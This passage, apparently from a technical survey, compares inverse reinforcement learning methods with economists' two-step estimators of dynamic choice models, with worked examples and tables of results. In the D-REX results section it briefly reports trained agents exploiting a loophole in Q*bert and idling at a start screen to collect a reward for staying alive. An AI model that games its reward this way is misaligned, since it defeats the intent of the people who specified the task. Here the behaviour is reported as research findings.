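If the estimated gain is $\hat k$, a higher gain $k'$ is no better when $q\le\hat kk'$, and a lower one is no better when $q\ge\hat kk'$. With $\hat k=1$ and alternatives of 0.9 and 1.1, the weight $q$ must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Closer alternatives narrow this range. The economist needs alternatives in both directions, because higher gains alone give only an upper limit. Bajari and colleagues also provide an estimator that reports a set of parameters when the comparisons do not identify a single value.

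Nobody observed the altered policies or measured their results. The economist ranks them as worse only by assuming that the observed agent optimises. The 2020 method of Self and colleagues instead treats every off-trajectory pair as an example of optimal behaviour. The economists' approach is closer to robotics methods that rank deliberately degraded behaviour below a demonstration.

An error in the first step shifts all the comparisons together. If the estimated gain is 1.1 and the alternatives are 10 per cent above and below it, the range for $q$ becomes 1.09 to 1.33, which excludes the true value. The same happens in the lane example. As the changes to both gains, up and down, get smaller, the comparisons approach the optimality conditions behind the earlier formulas, so they amplify errors in the gains just as much.

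Errors in the policy also change which states the simulation visits, as in any rollout. Bajari and colleagues point out that estimating values consistently requires good estimates of the policy and transitions at every state reachable from the starting one. For states that never occur in the data, they suggest either extrapolating from an assumed functional form or leaving out the optimality conditions at those states. The observer in the lane example has the same two options when choosing where to query.

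### How large the first-stage bias can be

Bajari and colleagues tested the method on the machine problem with $\mu=1$, $R=4$ and $\beta=0.9$, using normally distributed shocks. The table shows the results from 500 simulated data sets of each size.

| Observations | Mean estimate of $\mu$ | Standard error | Mean estimate of $R$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 3.57 | 2.35 |
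| 100 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 4.00 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 4.02 | 0.53 |

With 50 observations, both cost estimates are about 11 per cent too low on average. This bias is much smaller than the spread between samples, and it almost disappears with 200 observations.

The bias was more persistent in a simulated market with up to three firms that invest, enter and leave. A firm that left received a scrap value of 6, but the average estimate was 5.30 with 100 periods of data and only 5.38 with 400. When Bajari and colleagues replaced the estimated first-step functions with the true ones, the bias disappeared, so it must have come from the first step. The estimated cost of investment, by contrast, was almost exactly right at every sample size. A data set of 100 periods contained about 250 investment decisions but only about 25 entries or exits, so the estimated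 exit policy was much less accurate than the estimated investment policy.

An alternative second step did better. It chooses the parameters so that the model's predictions match the recorded average rates of investment, entry and exit, along with a few covariances. Errors at individual states partly cancel in these averages, and the mean estimate of the scrap value was between 6.02 and 6.09. This method loses some of the computational advantage because the economist has to solve for the optimal investment at each state, which was easy in this example but may not be in others.

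### Iterating between the two steps

The first stage estimates the policy without requiring it to be optimal for *some* preferences. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002), in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, use this requirement to improve the estimate. They estimate the preferences using the initial choice probabilities, compute new probabilities from the model with these preferences, and use them with the recorded choices to estimate the preferences again. One round gives a Hotz–Miller estimator, and the limit of many rounds is Rust's estimator.

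In very large samples, every estimator in the sequence has the same distribution as maximum likelihood, so iterating brings no benefit. In finite samples, more rounds improve precision but take more computing. In the 1999 working-paper version, the second round improved precision a lot, and continuing to maximum likelihood improved it only a little more.

The case for iterating seems stronger in games. Aguirregabiria and Mira's *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (2007) describes two-step estimators as "seriously biased in small samples" and recommends iteration particularly where the first-stage probabilities are very imprecise or unavailable. But in a comment on the paper, Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010) give an example in which the iterated estimator may not approach the true parameters however much data there is. Each round replaces the players' policies with best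 responses, and this process can fail to reach some equilibria.

Iteration would not change the estimate for the lane vehicle. The observer infers two weights from two gains, and the optimal controller for those weights has the same gains, so the second round would start from the same controller as the first. The machine problem has five replacement probabilities but only two costs. Most sets of five probabilities are not optimal for any pair of costs, so imposing optimality removes some of the sampling error. An observer of the driver could also reduce sampling error this way by assuming a cost with fewer weights than the controller has gains, for instance by setting $q_1=q_2$.

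### Making the second step insensitive to the first

A different remedy leaves the first step as it is and changes the equation that links it to the preferences. Let $\gamma$ be the first-stage policy and let $M(\theta,\gamma)$ be the average of an estimating equation that equals zero at the true values $\theta_0$ and $\gamma_0$. Treat both as single numbers for simplicity. If the economist inserts an estimate $\hat\gamma$ and solves for $\hat\theta$, a first-order expansion gives

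$$\hat\theta-\theta_0\approx-\frac{\partial M/\partial\gamma}{\partial M/\partial\theta}\,(\hat\gamma-\gamma_0).$$

The fraction is the amplification factor. *Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation* (Chernozhukov, Escanciano and colleagues, 2022) adds a correction to the equation so that $\partial M/\partial\gamma$ is zero at the true values. Estimating equations with this property are called *orthogonal*. An error in the first step then affects $\hat\theta$ only through second-order terms, which are much smaller when the error is small.

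The scalar control problem shows the effect. There the cost weight is $q=k^2$. Suppose the true gain is 1, but the observer fits the controller with a penalty on large coefficients, a form of *regularisation*, and gets $\hat k=0.9$. Inserting this estimate gives $q=0.81$. The recorded actions still contain evidence of the mistake, because they are systematically larger than the fitted controller predicts. From these residuals the observer can estimate the missing part of the gain:

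$$\hat d=-\frac{\sum_i x_i\,(u_i+\hat kx_i)}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Without noise, $\hat d=0.1$. The corrected weight is $\hat k^2+2\hat k\hat d=0.99$, so the error falls from 19 per cent to 1 per cent.

In the general method, the correction is also a weighted average of residuals, but the weights are a second unknown function that the economist must estimate. In Chernozhukov and colleagues' simplest example, the remaining bias is exactly the average product of the two functions' errors. If each function is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, the bias is 0.01. They also use *cross-fitting*, which splits the data into groups and computes each group's residuals with functions fitted to the other groups. Otherwise, a flexible function could fit the noise in its own data and make the residuals too small.

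The correction removes bias but does not supply missing information. If the observer had fitted the scalar controller by ordinary least squares, $\hat d$ would be exactly zero on the same data, and there would be nothing to correct. Random errors in least-squares gains would still affect the lane driver's weights, with the same amplification as before. The correction is therefore most useful for neural networks and other regularised controllers.

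#### A simulated test with many state variables

Chernozhukov and colleagues tried the correction on a replacement problem similar to Rust's, with six state variables and ten periods of data per person. They estimated the choice probabilities by Lasso, a regression that shrinks coefficients and sets many to zero. The table shows the results for the replacement cost in 500 simulated data sets. Coverage is the share of nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true cost.

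| Features in the first step | People | Bias, uncorrected | Bias, corrected | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 17% | 96% |
| Linear | 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0% | 21% |
| With squares and products | 100 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 82% | 96% |
| With squares and products | 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0% | 94% |

Without the correction, a hundred times more data hardly reduced the bias. The correction removed most of it in every row, but with linear features a bias of 0.05 remained. In the largest sample, the standard error was only 0.02, so most confidence intervals did not contain the true cost, a problem that richer features solved.

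#### What the correction would require in the control setting

To correct the 2020 method in this way, an observer would need recorded actions throughout the queried region. The weight on each residual depends on how much the queries rely on its state compared with how often that state appears in the data. In an earlier version of the paper, Chernozhukov, Escanciano and colleagues (2016) give an example from consumer demand where the weight's denominator contains the density of observed prices. When a flexible controller is queried beyond the recorded range, the corresponding denominator is zero, and the observer has no residuals with which to correct the controller.

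The observer would also need separate corrections for the dynamics and, with partial measurements, for the estimated states. The discrete-choice application has three correction terms for three first-step estimates. Cross-fitting is also difficult because successive moments of one trajectory are not independent samples. The 2016 version suggests averaging over time when the data come from a single decision maker, but adds that its large-sample theory does not cover that case. Several independent demonstrations would avoid this problem, but an observer who has them may not need synthetic pairs.

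### The return to inverse reinforcement learning

Machine learning researchers and economists derive the logit formula from different assumptions. In maximum-entropy IRL, a demonstrator who values randomness, like the agent of Cao and colleagues, takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Economists attribute the same probabilities to shocks that they do not observe. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that maximum causal entropy IRL, Rust's algorithm, the Hotz–Miller method and its iterated version all belong to one class of optimisation problems. The methods differ in how they approximate the optimal value function, which explains why some are faster.

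Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, had already brought the two-step method into IRL. They estimate choice probabilities from demonstrations and use the Hotz–Miller representation of the value function, so they do not have to solve the planning problem again for every candidate reward. On standard benchmarks, they report speed-ups of up to five times over maximum-entropy IRL without loss of reward quality.

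That result requires enough demonstrations for the first step. If a demonstrator passes through a state only once, the raw frequencies give the chosen action a probability of 1 and the others 0, so the log ratio is infinite. The observer then has to fit a policy with an assumed form, using data from other states, and is again querying an estimated controller. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) treats offline IRL and the economists' discrete-choice models together. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function with the smallest average loss on the recorded data.

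## Treating the controller's output as worse than the demonstration

An observer can label synthetic behaviour as optimal, label it as worse than the demonstration, rank it against other synthetic behaviour, or ask a person to judge it. The 2020 method of Self and colleagues takes the first approach, treating the estimated controller's actions as optimal. Economists take an approach similar to the second, treating altered versions of an estimated policy as worse than the estimate. An imperfect controller does a different kind of harm under each of the four approaches.

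The one-variable control problem from the previous section, where the true weight is $q=1$ and the best gain is 1, shows how the first two labels differ. A gain $k$ has a cost no greater than that of a higher gain $k'$ exactly when $q\le kk'$, and no greater than that of a lower gain $k'$ exactly when $q\ge kk'$.

Suppose the observer estimates the gain as 0.9. If it labels this controller optimal, it infers the wrong value, $q=0.81$, but if it labels the controller worse than the recorded demonstration, it infers $q\ge0.9$, which is true but less specific. An estimate of 1.1 gives $q=1.21$ when labelled optimal and $q\le1.1$ when labelled worse. A perfect estimate labelled worse gives no information, because the controller and the demonstration then have equal costs for every $q$.

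But the label can be false. If the demonstrator steers too gently, with a gain of 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is better than the demonstration. Labelling it as worse implies $q\le0.72$, which excludes the true value. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) point out in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that a controller fitted by behavioural cloning, which they call a cloned policy or *clone*, may do slightly better than a demonstrator whose mistakes are roughly random.

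### Low rewards for actions the demonstrator did not take

Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, split IRL into two ordinary learning problems. A classifier first learns a score $h(s,a)$ for each action, with the expert's action scoring highest. A regression then turns the scores into a reward. If one interprets the score as the total value of an action, the reward is what remains after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

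$$r(s,a)=h(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\max_b h(s',b).$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, an expert action that scores 2 and leads to a state whose best score is also 2 has an immediate reward of $2-1.8=0.2$. An alternative that scores 1 and leads to a state whose best score is 0 has an immediate reward of 1. The expert gives up 0.8 in immediate reward to reach the state with the higher best score.

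To calculate this, the observer must know where the alternative leads, but a record of the expert's behaviour contains only the expert's own transitions. Klein and colleagues report good results with such data "up to the use of some heuristics", and *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse* (Klein, 2013) devotes a section to a heuristic for this case. One possible rule gives every untried action a lower reward than any computed for a recorded action. In the example, the alternative's reward would then be below 0.2 instead of 1, and the inferred reward would no longer reflect the expert's sacrifice, much as in Lazzati and colleagues' result for expert-only data.

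The rule also penalises actions that are just as good as the expert's. A driver who always takes the left of two equally short roads gives no evidence against the right-hand road. If the left road closes, a planner using the inferred reward might take a long detour to avoid the right-hand one.

Classifier errors have a different effect. If the classifier gives the wrong action the highest score in some state, the formula produces a reward for which that action is optimal, as if the observer had labelled it optimal. Adding the same number $b(s)$ to every score in a state is harmless, because it changes the reward by $b(s)-\gamma b(s')$, which is potential shaping. Changing the gap between two scores can do harm, and correct classification doesn't rule this out because it determines only which action scores highest.

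Klein and colleagues prove that the expert's policy is nearly optimal for the computed reward. This shows that the reward is consistent with the expert's policy, but a reward of zero everywhere would be too. They tested the method on a car that has to get out of a valley and on simulated highway driving, and it compared well with other methods of the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (2015) extends the method to states described by objects and the relations between them.

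The more recent *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) needs no rule for untried actions. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses at random, with better actions more likely. A classifier estimates the probability of each action, and repeated regressions solve a linear equation for the reward. As in the economists' models, rare actions are a source of large errors.

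### Samples from a policy that is still learning

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward (in the simplest case, with deterministic dynamics). The log-probability of a demonstration $\tau_E$ is then

$$R(\tau_E)-\log Z,$$

where $Z$ adds up $e^{R(\tau)}$ over all possible trajectories. The fit raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the alternatives in $Z$. There are usually too many alternatives to list, so the observer has to sample them. Brown and colleagues cite earlier methods that used uniformly random trajectories or small perturbations of the demonstrations. Guided cost learning, a method from 2016, samples from a policy trained on the current reward, so that the samples include the alternatives that the current reward rates highly.

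These methods can divide each sample's contribution to $Z$ by the probability of drawing it, which corrects for how often the sampler produces each kind of trajectory, so they do not have to assume that each sample is worse than the demonstration. An estimated controller could therefore serve as the sampler even if it is inaccurate, as long as it sometimes produces each important alternative. Suppose it produces trajectory A 90 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and C never. The correction works for A and B, but C never enters the estimate of $Z$, so the fit can give C a very high reward without penalty.

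*Adversarial* IRL trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's actions from the learner's. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay describe the version called AIRL in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020). Its discriminator has the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $f$ is the learned reward. Training pushes $D$ towards 1 on demonstrated pairs and towards 0 on the learner's pairs. The learner then trains on the new reward, produces new samples, and the cycle repeats.

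A perfectly trained discriminator gives

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)=\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the demonstrator and the learner produce the pair. If the demonstrator produces a pair three times as often as the learner, this signal is 1.10, and the learner should produce it more often. If the learner produces it twice as often as the demonstrator, the signal is −0.69.

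Once the learner's samples and the demonstrations are indistinguishable, $D$ is one half everywhere and the signal is zero. The label "worse" is then wrong for the learner's samples, but does no harm on average because identical pairs carry opposite labels equally often. The learned reward $f$ equals $\log\pi$ rather than zero, and Cao and colleagues found that this is compatible with any policy. *OPIRL* (Hoshino, Ota and colleagues, 2021) explains that AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward $r$ and a potential-shaping term. Under some assumptions, $r$ recovers the true reward up to a constant. With few demonstrations, though, a flexible discriminator can still separate the two sets by accidental details, which gives the learner a signal unrelated to how well it performs.

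The learner's changing behaviour helps correct the reward. If the reward for drifting sideways is too high, the learner starts to drift, the discriminator labels those samples as the learner's, and the reward for drifting falls. A fixed estimate of the demonstrator might never drift, so the error could remain. This correction requires running the learner repeatedly in the real system or an accurate simulator, and the lane observer may not have access to either.

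OPIRL reduces the number of runs by comparing the demonstrator with a *replay buffer* of the learner's past behaviour. The buffer contains attempts from early in training, so its distribution can still differ from the demonstrator's after the current policy matches the demonstrator, in which case the discriminator still provides a signal. Hoshino and colleagues report similar or better performance than earlier IRL methods with far fewer interactions.

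### A language model's own answers as the worse ones

Developers can use the same label to train language models. A model fine-tuned on human-written answers is a behavioural clone of the people who wrote them. In self-play fine-tuning, from 2024, the model answers the same prompts, and training raises the probability of the human answer relative to the model's own. The updated model then generates the answers that are labelled worse in the next round. Demonstration-based reward learning, also from 2024, fits a reward that separates the human answers from the model's and uses that reward to train the model. As in adversarial IRL, the comparison becomes uninformative once the model's answers have the same distribution as the human answers.

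The label depends only on who wrote the answer, so the reward may measure authorship instead of quality. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 90 per cent of the model's answers and 10 per cent of the human ones, while 70 per cent of the model's answers and 80 per cent of the human ones are correct. If the two features are independent, the best discriminator gives a correct answer with the phrase a score of −2.06 and a wrong answer without it a score of 1.79. The wrong answer gets a much higher reward because the phrase distinguishes the two writers much better than correctness does.

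If the model drops the phrase, a discriminator trained on its new answers has to rely on other differences, including correctness. A developer who uses the first reward to judge other models keeps its error. More rounds do not help where the model's answer is better than the human one, because the label ranking it lower is false.

### Ranking by the amount of noise

Brown and colleagues' method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), mainly compares degraded versions of a clone with one another. The observer first fits the clone to the demonstrations. At noise level $\epsilon$, a random action replaces the clone's action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The observer runs several trajectories at each level, ranks them on the assumption that less noise means better behaviour, and fits a reward to the ranking. A new policy then learns to maximise this reward.

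If $P$ contains the pairs in which trajectory $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the reward $R_\theta$ minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\frac1{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\log\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}},$$

where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards along the trajectory. If the better trajectory's total is 2 higher, the pair contributes 0.13 to the loss. If it is 2 lower, the pair contributes 2.13. Once every pair is in the right order, doubling all the rewards reduces the loss further, so the ranking does not determine their scale.

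Features that become rarer as noise increases tend to get a positive weight, and features that are equally common at every level tend to get none. A ranking can therefore contain information that optimal behaviour does not. Brown and colleagues give the example of an agent whose three actions lead to different states. The agent's choice shows which state is best, while a ranking would also show how the other two compare. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, each random correct comparison halves the set of compatible rewards, so seven comparisons would leave less than 1 per cent of it. They acknowledge that sampling such comparisons is infeasible and use noise as a substitute. A false comparison would remove the true reward from the set.

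In the lane example, the driver's steering does not reveal the coefficient $c$ of the product term $2c\,e_1e_2$. Over a finite trajectory, this term adds $c\,e_1(T)^2-c\,e_1(0)^2$ to the cost. Two trajectories that start at the same offset and end at the centre get the same addition, so ranking them gives no information about $c$. If noise leaves one vehicle off centre at the end, the comparison depends on $c$. However, the driver never ranked these trajectories, so any conclusion about $c$ comes from the assumption that the noisier trajectory is worse.

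#### Results on simulated robots and games

Brown and colleagues used partly trained agents as demonstrators to leave room for improvement. They recorded one 1,000-step demonstration for each of two simulated robots and ten demonstrations for each of seven Atari games. They then generated 100 synthetic trajectories per task, at 20 noise levels for the robots and five for the games. The noisy clones ran in the real simulator, so errors in a learned dynamics model could not affect the ranking.

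The policies trained on the inferred rewards outperformed the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. On the robot tasks, they scored 2,072 against 1,168 for Hopper and 973 against 188 for HalfCheetah. The table gives the scores for the games, and its last column shows an agent trained without the demonstrations, on a fixed reward of 1 per step.

| Game | Best demonstration | Clone, average | D-REX, average | Fixed reward, average |
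|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

The fixed reward also beat the best demonstration in three games, because an agent that stays alive longer often scores more. Outperforming the demonstrator is therefore weak evidence that an inferred reward matches the demonstrator's. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence, because an agent can survive in those games by doing nothing and the fixed reward failed completely. D-REX exploited a known loophole in Q*bert. The D-REX scores are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

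In Q*bert, the clone's average score was also higher than the best demonstration's, so an observer that labelled the clone's behaviour as worse than the demonstrations would have been wrong. Ranking noisy versions of the clone against each other avoids that mistake.

#### When more noise improves the behaviour

The ranking is wrong if random actions are better than the clone's. Suppose there are $|A|$ possible actions, one of them best, and the clone picks the best one with probability $\beta$ in every state. Brown and colleagues show that with noise $\epsilon$ the probability of a wrong action is

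$$p_\epsilon=(1-\beta)(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}.$$

The error rate increases with noise only if $\beta>1/|A|$. With four actions and $\beta=0.6$, it rises from 40 per cent without noise to 75 per cent when every action is random. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls from 90 to 75 per cent, and the ranking is reversed. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the clone is much better than a random policy. They also extend the classical imitation bound to a noisy clone and find that the upper bound on its loss grows with $\epsilon$, but this does not prove that the actual loss grows.

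A clone can also be much better than random on average but fail in one important state. In Breakout, the player must release a new ball after losing one. Brown and colleagues found that a clone without noise may never do this, so they set the lowest noise level for the games at 2 per cent instead of zero.

Suppose the clone keeps each ball in play for 100 steps on average, scores one point per step, and never releases a new ball. In 1,000 steps it scores about 100 points. With 2 per cent noise and four possible actions, it releases a ball by accident once every 200 steps on average. If the noise hardly affects its play otherwise, it scores about 380 points. Ranking the noise-free clone first would teach the reward model that waiting without a ball is better than playing.

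Brown and colleagues saw a similar failure in practice. The learned reward was often slightly positive just for staying alive, and the trained agent sometimes stayed at the start screen and collected it. They fixed this by adding four trajectories in which the player does nothing and ranking them last. This uses knowledge about games that neither the demonstrations nor the clone provided.

The ranking method underlying D-REX tolerated wrong labels on up to about 15 per cent of pairs in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Those errors came from randomly swapping neighbouring trajectories, so they partly cancelled out, but the errors from a stuck clone all bias the ranking in the same direction. With five noise levels, if the level ranked first is really the worst, four of the ten pairs of levels are labelled wrongly.

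Even when the noisier policy is worse on average, a single trajectory from it may not be. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay note in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) that the damage depends on whether noise hits vital states. Suppose a task has one vital step, and a random action there ruins the trajectory. If one trajectory has 10 per cent noise and another has 20 per cent, they turn out equally well 74 per cent of the time. The less noisy one is better 18 per cent of the time and worse 8 per cent of the time. To avoid such cases, Chen and colleagues investigate systematic ways of degrading trajectories.

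### Fitting the relation between noise and performance

In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues make a different objection to D-REX. Its loss uses the order of the noise levels but not the distances between them. Take three trajectories with increasing noise and total rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. With $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed, the loss is smallest when

$$r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2}.$$

The result is the same whether the middle trajectory has 1 per cent noise or 50 per cent. If the true scores at 0, 10 and 100 per cent noise are 100, 90 and 0, the loss favours a score of 50 for the middle trajectory. In practice, the reward model has to fit many overlapping trajectories, so it cannot always place each total at the midpoint. The theorem identifies a bias in the loss, but experiments are needed to show how much it matters.

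Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls with noise in five Atari games and five simulated control tasks, using policies trained with three learning algorithms. An S-shaped curve fitted the results with an average $R^2$ of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relation that D-REX assumes. But they added the noise to policies trained on the true reward, and a clone of a poor demonstrator may behave differently.

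Their method is called Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR). It first runs AIRL on the demonstrations to get an initial reward and policy. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the initial reward, and fits the curve

$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0$$

to the scores, where $\eta$ is the noise level and $c$, $k$, $x_0$ and $y_0$ are fitted constants. Finally, it trains a new reward whose total along each trajectory should equal the curve's value at that noise level. The loss is the mean squared difference,

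$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(R_\theta(\tau)-\sigma(\eta)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The curve smooths out irregularities in the initial reward but is still derived from it, so if the initial reward is wrong in the same direction at every noise level, the curve is wrong too. The curve can only rise or only fall as noise increases, so it cannot represent a clone that improves with a little noise and deteriorates with more.

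The initial reward may also be unreliable for noisier behaviour, where the method needs it most, because AIRL trains it only on the demonstrations and the current policy's samples. Chen and colleagues therefore use a version they call Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the learner's policy during training and reweights the samples to correct for it.

The table shows how well the inferred reward correlated with the true reward on three simulated robots, averaged over five runs.

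| Source of the noisy trajectories | How the reward was fitted | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Ranking | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Clone | Curve | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| AIRL | Ranking | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| AIRL | Curve | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| Noisy-AIRL | Ranking | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | Curve | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

With a cloned policy, replacing the ranking with the curve changed the correlation by less than 0.04 on every robot. Both versions failed on Hopper, although D-REX had done well there with Brown and colleagues' demonstrations. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of cloned data to covariate shift. The large improvement on Ant required both the curve and the trajectories from Noisy-AIRL. So the repair works best when the observer stops using an estimate of the demonstrator and trains a new policy in the environment.

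Policies trained on the SSRR rewards scored 2.6 to 3.3 times as much as the best demonstration, compared with 1.3 to 1.8 times for D-REX. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained on whichever of five inferred rewards correlated best with the true one, which a user who does not know the true reward could not do.

A real robot arm also learned a topspin stroke in table tennis using SSRR, from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. Its successful returns were 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations. The stroke succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for AIRL.

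### Asking a person to judge synthetic behaviour

If a person judges the synthetic behaviour, the observer does not have to assume that it is good or bad. This can work even when the person could not perform the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the person to a sports coach, whose feedback helps athletes do things the coach cannot demonstrate.

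Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose a method of this kind called ReQueST. It does not clone a demonstrator. It learns a model of the starting states and the dynamics from trajectories of random actions, and then constructs a hypothetical trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau).$$

Here $J$ measures how useful the user's judgement would be, $p$ is the probability of the trajectory under the model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory must be. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the predicted reward is an average of fixed values for the three categories.

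ReQueST uses four versions of $J$. One selects trajectories on which the networks disagree, and another selects trajectories unlike those already labelled. A third selects trajectories with low predicted rewards, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour. The fourth selects trajectories with high predicted rewards, in case the reward model wrongly assigns high rewards to bad behaviour. For the lane observer that inferred a negative weight on offset, the fourth version would produce a query showing the vehicle far outside its lane, and the driver would reject it at once.

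The clearest results came from a navigation task with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the corner opposite the trap and rarely went near it. In testing, it started beside the trap. ReQueST learned to classify all unsafe states correctly without visiting any of them while learning the reward, and its final agent never entered the trap. Two baselines that used only real trajectories from the training environment as queries identified no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed this task to give freely chosen queries an advantage. A simpler baseline that drew positions at random from the whole map also learned the task, though more slowly.

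Choosing queries carefully mattered more in a car-racing game, where ReQueST did much better than random sampling from the model. Car racing worked best when every trajectory obeyed the learned dynamics, whereas navigation required $\lambda=0$, which allows impossible movements.

An inaccurate model does less harm here than an inaccurate controller does under the other labels. Suppose the model shows the vehicle returning smoothly when it would really skid. The user's approval is still correct, because ReQueST attaches the label to the state shown. The error occurs later, when the agent plans with the same model, which wrongly predicts a smooth return. If the observer attached the label to the steering action alone, the reward itself would be wrong.

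All the users in these experiments were simulated and always labelled states according to the true reward. Real people make mistakes, and Reddy and colleagues note that unfamiliar situations can be hard to interpret. The labels also reflect the preferences of whoever gives them, so if the driver being studied has left and someone else labels the states, the observer would learn that person's preferences instead of the driver's.

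Even perfect labels would not recover the driver's weights. Reddy and colleagues fix the reward for each category in advance, so the labels can show that a large offset is unacceptable but not how much steering effort the driver would accept to avoid a smaller one.
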